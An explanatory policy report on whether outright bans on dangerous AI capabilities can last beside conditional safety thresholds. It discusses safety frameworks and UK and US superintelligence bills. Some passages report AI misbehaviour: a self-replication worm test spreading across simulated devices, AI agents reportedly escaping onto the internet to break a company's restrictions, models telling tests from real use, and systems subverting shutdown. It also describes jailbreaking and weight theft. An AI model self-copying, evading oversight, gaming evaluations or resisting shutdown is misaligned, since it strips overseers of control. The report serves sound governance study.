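# Whether bans on AI capabilities can hold once conditional safety thresholds are adopted

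## What a ban and a safety threshold are, and what it means for a ban to hold

AI governance is the laws, treaties and company policies that limit how people build and use artificial intelligence. A growing part of it concerns capabilities, which are what an AI system is able to do, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network unaided. Among people who think some capabilities are too dangerous to leave unrestricted, some want governments to forbid them outright, while others would allow them once developers have met stated safety conditions. Proposals and policies of both kinds now exist, and it is an open question whether an outright ban can last alongside rules that allow the same capabilities conditionally.

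A categorical prohibition, or outright ban, forbids something regardless of the safeguards that accompany it. Consumer law has many such bans. Randolph and Rotenberg (2024), in *The AI Red Line Challenge*, give the example of lawn darts, which the US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned in 1988 after the game had caused a few deaths. After the ban, a better warning label could not make lawn darts legal to sell.

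A conditional threshold allows something once the developer meets stated safety conditions, or demands safeguards once a system reaches a stated level. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used the second kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its policy, which defines a "Capability Threshold" as a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the existing safeguards no longer suffice and the company has to upgrade them. This is an if-then commitment, in which the developer promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model reaches capability X, and to delay if they are not. Such commitments make up much of the frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which AI companies state which capabilities trigger which safeguards.

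A ban with a release condition, which forbids something until a stated condition is met, falls between a plain ban and a safety threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a rule roughly like this in November 2026. According to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each AI company would adopt common limits on its models and would not cross a limit until the company's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

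### One rule in three forms

The differences are easier to see in a single invented rule. Let it concern AI systems that copy themselves to other computers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an AI agent setting up a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), its application code and the software it runs on. The worry is that once copies run in places their makers do not know about, nobody can easily track them down or shut them off. Here are three ways to write the rule:

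- *Outright ban:* "No one may build or operate an AI system that can copy itself to other computers without human supervision."
- *Conditional threshold:* "No one may build or operate such a system unless an independent tester has confirmed that its developer can find every copy and shut it down within an hour."
- *Ban with a release condition:* "No one may build or operate such a system. This ban ends when the treaty's scientific council finds, by a two-thirds vote, that reliable methods exist for finding and shutting down every copy."

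If nobody can reliably find and shut down the copies on the day the rule takes effect, all three versions forbid the same thing to the same people.

Suppose that five years later one company develops a method that works. Under the outright ban, it would still have to persuade lawmakers to repeal the rule. Under the threshold, it can go ahead once it passes the tester's evaluation, while its competitors stay barred until they pass too. Under the ban with a release condition, the company still may not proceed on its own evidence. The council must first make a single finding about the state of the science, which lifts the ban for all developers at once, including those who have never shown that they can use the method.

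The versions also differ in what happens if the method later stops working. A developer subject to the threshold no longer meets the condition and has to stop, but a ban that the council has lifted stays lifted unless it includes terms for bringing it back.

A threshold works as a ban for as long as nobody can meet its conditions. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "Critical" tier for models that could open unprecedented routes to severe harm. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the tier requires a halt to further development until safeguards and security controls meet a Critical standard. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* quotes wording under which the halt lasts until OpenAI has specified that standard. OpenAI cannot meet a standard it has not yet written, so until then the tier works as a ban. But OpenAI can write the standard itself,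 which would be a much smaller step than repealing a law.

A rule called a red line may be an outright ban or a conditional rule. The Global Call, a campaign launched at the United Nations in September 2025, defines red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". This is the language of an outright ban, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces it to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. Yet the campaign's example of a red line on self-replication covers only systems that copy or greatly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization", so a person's sign-off would satisfy it. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* lists a version without that exception, under which AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves.

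An outright ban is less flexible than a safety threshold but requires less judgement, with no tester to appoint and no council to lobby. A former researcher at a leading AI company, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

### Bans on capabilities and bans on uses

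All three versions of the invented rule are about what a system can do. A capability ban forbids building a system that can do a certain thing, even if its owner never uses it that way. A use ban only forbids using a system for a certain purpose. For example, "No one may direct an AI system to copy itself onto another person's computer" would be a use ban, and a laboratory could keep a model capable of this on its own machines without breaking the rule.

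Most of the AI bans governments have written are use bans, including most of the prohibitions in the European Union's AI Act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the laws, draft bills and official guidance of twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer. It identifies 127 prohibitions: 90 on a use, 24 on a capability and 13 on a harmful outcome. About half of the use prohibitions are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions. The preference for use bans is understandable, since courts and police are used to judging conduct. But an authority can enforce a use ban only after someone has misused the system, whereas a tester can look for a capability before release.

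### What a threshold measures

Looking for a capability requires knowing when it might appear in a model's development. Bengio and colleagues describe the stages of building a frontier model, which is one at or near the state of the art. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from an enormous body of text and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model. One important method is reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers then connect the model to other software, such as tools for browsing the web or planning long tasks, and release it. Each step can add abilities. A model that cannot copy itself after pre-training may be able to after reinforcement learning, or once somebody gives it the right tools.

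A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which extra duties begin. To find out whether a model has reached it, developers and outside testers give the model tasks that resemble the dangerous activity, and have "red teams" of people search for ways to make it misbehave. The thresholds are mostly described in words, so somebody has to decide which test results meet them. One of Anthropic's, for example, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Bengio and colleagues also stress that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test can miss an ability that the model has.

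The result of a self-copying test depends heavily on how the test is set up. In October 2026, Anthropic planted an AI "worm" on one of eight simulated devices and gave it the task of spreading to the rest (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models managed individual steps but not the whole sequence. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the experimenters had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without passwords. GLM-5.2 might have failed if the machines had had passwords. Whether it "can copy itself" is therefore partly a decision about what counts as a fair test, and under the invented rule that decision would determine whether anyone may lawfully run it.

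A compute threshold is a limit or trigger set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and a 2025 California law defines frontier models as those above 10<sup>26</sup>. Developers can estimate this number before training begins, when no capability test can be run. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that compute thresholds are usually used to determine which developers a rule covers, though they can also mark the point where development must stop. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes compute as the main trigger for a pause in development, with capability tests used to adjust the threshold over time.

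Compute is an imperfect proxy for ability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the existing legal thresholds also ignore the computing power a model uses while answering, although more of it can improve the answers considerably. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, so California's threshold would not cover them.

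Pachocki's proposal relies partly on a different stand-in, pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning (lower is better). It has a similar defect, since a limit on loss alone would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its more capable o3 model. In the figures that IT之家 reports from Kaplan's article, GPT-4.5 has a loss of 0.876 and o3 has 0.902, yet o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-4.5 only 137.

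### What it means for a ban to hold

In this report, a ban's durability is how long it keeps its scope and people obey it. This is a stricter test than whether the ban is formally in force, since a ban can remain so long after it has stopped restraining anyone. By this definition, a ban can end in at least five ways, only one of which requires a vote to abolish it.

That one is repeal. The United States ended its national prohibition of alcohol this way in 1933.

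Exceptions weaken a ban more slowly. The World Economic Forum's list includes a red line against AI systems physically attacking humans, "except (possibly)" in authorised settings such as regulated military applications. A single exception may leave most of a ban in place, but each one gives the next applicant a precedent, and a ban with enough exceptions is effectively a threshold.

Redefinition changes what a ban covers without changing its text. Anthropic's researchers split one small model across 15 cheap Android TV boxes because no single box had enough memory to hold it. If a regulator decided that a "copy" means a complete replica on one machine, a model that spread itself in pieces across several machines would fall outside a hypothetical ban on self-copying. The coverage of a compute limit can change even without a decision. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) finds that a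 fixed compute threshold covers more models every year.

Parties to a treaty or a joint pledge can also withdraw. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Some agreements make leaving easy through an escape clause, which lets a party drop a commitment, usually because a competitor is not keeping a similar one.

The last way a ban can fail is that people disobey it while its text remains in force, and this is the hardest failure to see from outside. Of the 39 absolute prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, 27 contain no mechanism for detecting a breach, a markedly higher share than among conditional bans. For most of these absolute bans, then, nobody has a specific duty to find out whether they are being broken, though this does not prove that they are.

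A ban with a release condition works as its drafters intended if it lifts when the condition is met. It fails if someone lifts it early or weakens the condition until it is easy to meet. A ban that nobody can break holds without effort. For example, a ban on self-copying by small models would have gone unbroken in October 2026, because none of them could complete the process in Anthropic's tests. A ban's record becomes informative once developers can break the ban and have something to gain from doing so.

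The three main views disagree about what happens in that period. The first is that only an outright ban can hold, because developers can claim to have met any stated condition. The second is that conditional thresholds are the limits people will keep, because they will evade or abandon a flat ban on something valuable. The third is that the durable rule is a ban with written terms for lifting it, which the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence proposes for AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

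## The case that only an outright ban can hold

Supporters of an outright ban want to prohibit superintelligence, not all AI development. Andrea Miotti founded and runs ControlAI, a non-profit that drafts bills and takes them to legislators. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he calls AI in general vital for defence, science and the economy. He uses "superintelligence" to mean swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control.

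In Chapter 8 of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) similarly wants governments to ban the few most dangerous developments, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence. He also wants institutions to use their judgement in managing the powerful general systems that already exist, where he expects many grey areas.

Lord Hunt, a Labour peer and former minister, shares most of Miotti's reasons but asks for less. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he supports a prohibition "for the foreseeable future" and wants development to proceed only in a safe and controllable way. That is closer to a ban that lifts once a condition is met than to an outright ban.

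### Testing a system more capable than its makers

A safety threshold requires a test that distinguishes safe systems from dangerous ones. Miotti doubts that anyone could devise one for superintelligence. In a June 2026 essay for the online magazine Persuasion, he explains that engineers grow AI systems from enormous amounts of data instead of writing them line by line. They can test what a model is good at and add guardrails, but they do not know how it works inside. Miotti cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that people understand maybe three percent of what happens inside AI models.

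Trials can show what a medicine does even when nobody fully understands how it works, and regulators approve some medicines on that basis. But a medicine has the same effect inside and outside a trial, whereas Bengio and colleagues warn that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

Testing also means running the system, which could do harm before the results are in. US Senator Bernie Sanders, who is sponsoring a ban, cites an incident at OpenAI that became public in July 2026. According to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more than 1,000 AI agents got onto the internet on their own and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

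However, developers may not jump from today's models to superintelligence in one step. They could test each generation, fix the problems they find and stop if the results get worse. The British government relies on something like this. In an answer to the House of Lords, reproduced by Westminster Brief, it said its AI Security Institute looks for emerging risks, including pathways to superintelligence. Miotti replies that capabilities are growing far faster than research into understanding and controlling AI. If he is right, each generation will be harder to check than the last.

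That argument is a good reason not to build superintelligence now, but it does not rule out a good enough test in the future. Some people who accept it therefore still want written terms for lifting the ban.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Hunt quotes a December 2025 AI Security Institute report warning that the worst case is a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, similarly argues that humanity would get only one chance to avoid extinction. Safety rules usually improve after accidents, as they did with lawn darts, but no regulator could respond to human extinction.

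Irreversible mistakes are a particular problem for a threshold because, unlike an outright ban, it requires somebody to decide again and again whether to approve a system. Suppose each approval of a very powerful system independently carries a 1% chance of a fatal error. After 50 approvals, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 40%.

But the same calculation applies to a ban. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone secretly builds the forbidden system, the chance over 50 years is also about 40%. Irreversibility therefore favours a ban only if people would break it less often than testers would approve a system they should have rejected.

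Miotti thinks they would, because building advanced AI takes a large industrial process that is hard to hide. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and the American company NVIDIA produces most of the leading designs. The data centres use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists tracked the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates with freely available satellite images. Those images show that a data centre exists but not what its owner is training there, and detecting superintelligence itself is harder.

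A ban could also do permanent harm if people keep dying of diseases that a superintelligence would have cured. Prohibitionists reply that ordinary AI can provide many of the same benefits. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced Britain's bill, told Parliament that AI promises vast benefits for science and medicine but that superintelligent AI "is different", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Nobody knows how much humanity would lose by stopping at ordinary AI.

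### Why they reject slowing down

To prohibitionists, the basic flaw of a safety threshold is that it lets development continue on set terms. A company that may proceed once it meets those terms has every reason to keep investing in the next level and to press for terms it can meet. Sanders's office notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to halt or pause under certain conditions, and accuses them of doing nothing meaningful to back up those promises.

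They have the same complaint about "pacing", the deliberate slowing of AI development that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for in September 2026. Miotti replied that merely slowing the path to superintelligence would not reduce the threat of extinction. Sanders compared the situation to racing towards a cliff, where "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal. You hit the brakes". The Orlando Advocate reprints his statement in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

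The comparison leaves out what people might do with the extra time. Researchers could use it to learn how to control more powerful systems, and governments could use it to negotiate the ban that Miotti wants. Miotti replies in Persuasion that no technical solution is in sight, and that even if a scientist found one, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without it. He also argues that delay makes a ban harder to enforce, because building superintelligence will take fewer resources as algorithms improve and chips become smaller and more efficient. Within a few years, he warns, it might take so few that nobody could monitor it, and terrorists might eventually be able to build it too.

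The second answer is awkward for Miotti's own position, because better chips and algorithms would also erode a ban that governments had adopted in time. Governments would have to extend the ban to smaller and smaller computers or slow the research that makes small computers sufficient. ControlAI's British bill is meant to slow some of that research by outlawing automated AI research, but it does not stop chipmakers from making more efficient chips. The argument for acting quickly is therefore stronger than the argument that a ban would last.

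### A rule that many countries can defend

A ban can last only if the public supports it for decades, in countries that distrust one another. Prohibitionists think this is more likely if the rule is simple, much as the economist Thomas Schelling argued that simple limits are the easiest for adversaries to keep. Voters can understand "do not build it", while a threshold leaves them relying on specialists to interpret test results.

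Browne argues that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit it. Hunt cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent, which 98% of the world's countries have ratified. In a January 2026 Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), a speaker also cited Britain's 14-day limit on research with human embryos, which the Warnock committee proposed long before science had reached that point. Miotti points out that the October 2025 statement attracted signatures from both Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Signing a statement is much easier than enforcing a ban, but the signatures do suggest that people who agree on little else can support this one.

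Superintelligence is much harder to define than a 14-day limit, which only requires counting days. In the same answer to the Lords, the British government noted that people still disagree about what superintelligence is and whether it is achievable. ControlAI has used more than one definition. Its earlier *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* covered systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", while its current bill is about overpowering the British state.

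Even the meaning of "superintelligence" is contested. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that the US would "only encourage superintelligence", and ordered government documents to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* concluded that Trump did not know the word had a specific meaning. A ban on superintelligence will sound like a ban on AI to anyone who adopts his usage.

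Aguirre accepts that a prohibition needs definitions "as crisp as possible" and practical verification and enforcement. He would enforce it mainly through computing hardware, which governments can count and audit far more easily than software. He describes chips built to report their location, connect only to approved chips, or stop working unless an authority keeps renewing a licence. By capping how many chips can work together, a government could keep anyone from assembling a computer large enough for the forbidden system.

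A limit on hardware is clear, but it doesn't limit superintelligence itself. As algorithms improved, superintelligence would require less hardware, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit. Each change would require the kind of technical judgement that a simple rule was meant to avoid.

### The British bill

On 8 September 2026, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI wrote. Pinsent Masons quotes a definition from the bill that is almost identical to the one in ControlAI's own draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The draft covers any AI system that can seriously damage British security "because of its capabilities to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not require the system to be more intelligent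 than a person.

The draft makes it a crime to develop such a system intentionally or recklessly, or to deploy or operate one. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Someone who intentionally develops a superintelligence cannot use good intentions or compliance with a voluntary safety code as a defence.

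If the charge is recklessness, a court must consider any extra precautions the developer took, except those "designed to manage risks arising from, rather than to prevent," the development of superintelligence. Even an excellent plan for containing a superintelligence would therefore not help show that the developer had been careful. It could only reduce the sentence, since judges must consider safety measures when they set it.

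The draft also covers AI systems well short of superintelligence. It lists four "precursor skills": breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, each without meaningful human direction. Deliberately making an AI system materially better at any of these counts as helping to develop superintelligence. Good intentions are no defence, so the draft appears to cover a security company that trains an AI to break into networks so that its clients can fix the weaknesses.

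Automated AI research is a crime with the same maximum penalties, but only if an AI system shapes the aims or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each major stage. A company could therefore get around this part of the ban by having someone approve each stage in advance. If the AI proposed more than its supervisors could properly check, their approval would soon become a formality.

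Other AI development would stay legal as long as developers took precautions against improving the precursor skills. The Home Secretary would set these precautions, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data. The offences would not apply to work done wholly outside the United Kingdom, although the government would have to seek an international ban.

The draft sets no condition for lifting the ban, so Parliament would have to repeal or amend the law to allow superintelligence. But the Home Secretary could narrow the ban in practice. Ministers may specify by regulation which tests and thresholds count as evidence that a precursor skill has materially improved, and these regulations take effect unless Parliament objects. A minister who wanted to help the industry could choose tests that rarely detect an improvement, although the effect would be limited because courts would not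 have to treat those tests as conclusive.

Sobel's bill is unlikely to become law. It is a private member's bill, and these rarely pass without government support. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government will not support the bill but is exploring narrower measures on national security risks. Sobel expects the bill at least to make the government reckon with the threat. More than 70 parliamentarians from several parties have called on the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt it.

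### The American bills

ControlAI has also shared a draft with congressional offices in both parties. Miotti describes it as a ban on developing superintelligence that leaves companies free to develop other AI for defence and competitiveness. His description includes no condition for lifting the ban, and no member of Congress appears to have introduced the draft.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar changed the definition of superintelligence in their bill, which is now before Congress. The 3 September 2026 version of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would have covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. When they introduced the bill on 23 September, their summary described AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". A system that only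 matches human performance would meet the first definition but not the second. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. Individuals could face 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". For less powerful systems, Sanders and Casar propose a pause followed by a threshold. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and would last until a federal safety and review process was running. Developers could then deploy advanced AI with federal approval, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill therefore sets a condition for ending the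 pause, but only a new act of Congress could lift the ban on superintelligence.

This combination depends on a clear boundary between the systems that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence could approve and those that nobody could. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection has some merit, because the announcement of 3 September included systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" in the ban and also described AI agents that had already escaped their developers' control. If the ban covered current products, it would be much harder to sustain, because people would lose tools they already use as well as a technology that nobody has built.

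The Senate and House versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, are in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first. The Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, so Sanders and Casar may find more support if they reintroduce the bill, but President Trump could still veto it.

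## The case that conditional thresholds are the limits that can be kept

Holden Karnofsky did much of the early work on conditional limits. In 2023 he helped METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, design a company policy that would state in advance when development had to stop. He thought many more people would support a pause under stated conditions than an immediate one. A government that bans a capability before it has harmed anyone is asking companies and their customers to give up something valuable because of a forecast that many of them don't believe. A threshold requires them to give up little until tests show that the danger is close.

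METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the idea of conditional thresholds. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks.

### How an if-then commitment works

Karnofsky's example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) begins with a threat model, which is a specific account of how AI could cause harm. In this one, an AI model takes the place of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, so that many more people can make them.

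The next step is to set the capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. A model reaches it if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

Somebody then has to test for that ability. Ideally, testers would give two groups of novices basic equipment, give only one group the model, and see who built the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes. They can give volunteers laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism. They can also have a human expert advise the volunteers over a chat program, as a future AI might, and turn the conversations into questions for a model.

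The simplest tests ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. Answering them is much easier than guiding someone through making a weapon, so a model that does badly is probably far from the threshold, though one that does well may not have reached it either. Developers can therefore leave a buffer by requiring safeguards once tests suggest that the threshold is near.

The example requires two safeguards. Users can often "jailbreak" a model by wording a request so that it answers despite its training to refuse. The company may therefore release the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice, which it can test with a red team. Anyone who steals the model's weights can also train the refusals away, so the company has to store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to reach them.

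If the company cannot provide both safeguards, it must not release the model or even store it. In practice it would probably have to pause development at the first warning signs, because if it trained past the threshold, it would already have a model it was not allowed to keep.

### Agreeing on a condition

People can accept this arrangement without agreeing about how fast AI will advance. Those who think AI will soon be able to guide a novice through making a weapon expect the commitment to lead to safeguards soon, while those who think this is decades away expect it to require little more than testing. In the meantime, everyone can use models that lack the dangerous ability.

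Tying the rule to an ability also avoids having to guess a date. In remarks Anthropic published from the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, Amodei said that AI's general improvement was predictable but that it was very difficult to predict when a particular skill would appear.

The agreement might be abandoned when a model meets the condition. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a promise written in 2020 to pause if AI showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour, and points out that models have since done so without causing a pause. Nobody had made that promise, and people in 2020 might have picked warning signs that turned out to be less dangerous than they expected. But the example suggests that people get used to a warning sign as it approaches. A written threshold can prevent this only if the people who wrote it find it hard to change.

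*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from July 2026, shows how far agreement can go. It was signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. It warns that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that capabilities could then improve faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

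The letter calls for the ability to slow AI down but does not specify when anyone should use it. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan, policy researchers at the Institute for Progress, takes the letter's claims seriously enough to recommend preparing now, through measures that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. It also warns that slowing AI could deprive society of new cures and other large benefits. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, commented beside the letter that pacing would work only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse. More than a thousand people with competing employers agreed that the ability to slow AI should exist, which is an achievement, but they have not yet had to agree on a threshold for using it.

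### Safeguards by a deadline

A threshold gives a company a reason to build safeguards, which an outright ban does not. If the company expects a dangerous ability in three years, it can work out what protections it needs by then and how many people to hire. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes Anthropic as saying several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next safety standard in time. Karnofsky hoped companies would compete to build the best safeguards.

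He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and has seen the policy from inside the company. In his view, it made the company's models much harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons. The work needed many teams that had other priorities, and a public goal made it easier to get their help. He has an obvious interest in thinking well of the policy, but he is frank about where it failed.

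The failure concerned the next level of safeguards, which people at the company generally took to include protecting the weights from hackers working for governments. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well need these safeguards within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve them in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years. The urgency disappeared, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models had not reached the threshold, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

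A deadline therefore helps when engineers have a realistic chance of meeting it, but otherwise it gives the company an incentive to doubt its own tests. This is a serious limitation, because nobody yet knows how to build the safeguards that the most dangerous systems would need.

### Why Karnofsky wanted escape clauses

A company that keeps its promise to stop can lose ground to one that never made the promise. The world might then get an equally dangerous model from a less careful developer. METR proposed an escape clause for this situation. A company could continue if its competitors' work posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried every other way of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. It would also have to keep testing its models and pressing for limits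 on all developers, including itself.

Karnofsky's own wording in 2024 was much looser. It let a company drop its commitments if someone who was not keeping them was close to building more capable models. He reasoned that fully enforcing any rule on AI seemed extremely hard, and that partial enforcement could put responsible companies at a disadvantage in a race with very high stakes.

Under METR's version, using the clause would also serve as a warning, since a leading company would be announcing that it was doing something dangerous because nobody would stop its competitors. By 2026 Karnofsky no longer expected this to work. Anthropic had introduced stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that declared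 an emergency on such evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm, and that other developers would learn they could abandon inconvenient commitments without consequences.

Escape clauses make companies more willing to sign, but they also make each company's restraint depend on its least careful serious competitor. If every leading developer adopted Karnofsky's version, a single reckless one could free all the others from their limits.

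### A promise that its maker can rewrite

Critics object that a promise is not a commitment if the company can change it at any time. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement about its 2023 policy, calls the commitment to pause or delay when safety procedures fall behind perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. In 2026 Anthropic dropped what many people had understood as a promise to stop on its own if necessary, and some of them accused it of breaking its word.

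Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, replies that a voluntary pause was never a core aim. He wanted the policies to push companies to build safeguards, create agreement about the risks, and give lawmakers practices to copy. Once a few companies showed that a safeguard was practical, a government could more easily require it of everyone.

The early documents mostly support Karnofsky. METR wrote in 2023 that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argued that if the risk was large, the realistic answer was regulation. The Carnegie Endowment primer presents company policies partly as prototypes for rules that regulators could enforce. But the primer's general formula also includes "we will delay AI deployment and/or development" if needed, so readers had reason to expect a pause. Karnofsky's answer is a better defense of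 the general theory than of Anthropic.

Karnofsky also thinks that companies should revise these policies often. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he compares early commitments to a minimum viable product, a rough first version released to learn from its faults. Research on AI risk could take decades to mature, so he would rather companies try imperfect rules now and improve them. Revision can be slow, though. He began pressing for the 2026 change about a year before Anthropic adopted it.

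Frequent revision can weaken a limit, because a company can use it to lower a standard it is about to miss as well as to fix a bad test, and outsiders may struggle to tell which has happened. If the aim is regulation, however, a company's policy only has to last until lawmakers turn it into rules the company cannot rewrite. By Karnofsky's account, lawmakers had not come close to doing so by early 2026. Some new laws required companies to have a safety policy, but none required ambitious safeguards or a pause.

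### Amodei's proposal for a law

Anthropic had mostly supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety practices. In June 2026 it called for stronger rules in a framework published alongside Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei wanted compulsory outside testing and a government agency that could block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators inspect aircraft. The framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

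*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) expanded this into an outline for legislation. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes much of the proposed wording. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks each time they began training it or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the model, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable, but it would have to follow a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

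The proposal would also turn the if-then commitment into law by having the government block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei prefers this to caps on computing power. He suggests no threshold values himself and would have a qualified agency set them.

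Such a law would fix two weaknesses of the voluntary policies. Companies could no longer rewrite their own thresholds, and a careful American developer would need an escape clause less, because its American competitors would face the same rules. Foreign developers could still pull ahead. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the law's details, and Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture.

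Much would depend on the agency. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the requirements for risk reports and audits but doubts that they would have "teeth", since a company could technically comply with the law by filing a report that revealed little. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects disputes over which models to block because the science of assessing AI risk is immature. He would still prefer that the government, rather than the companies, make those decisions.

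### The waiting period

Amodei's other main proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. Diario TI notes an exception for safety work. The agency could extend the wait substantially.

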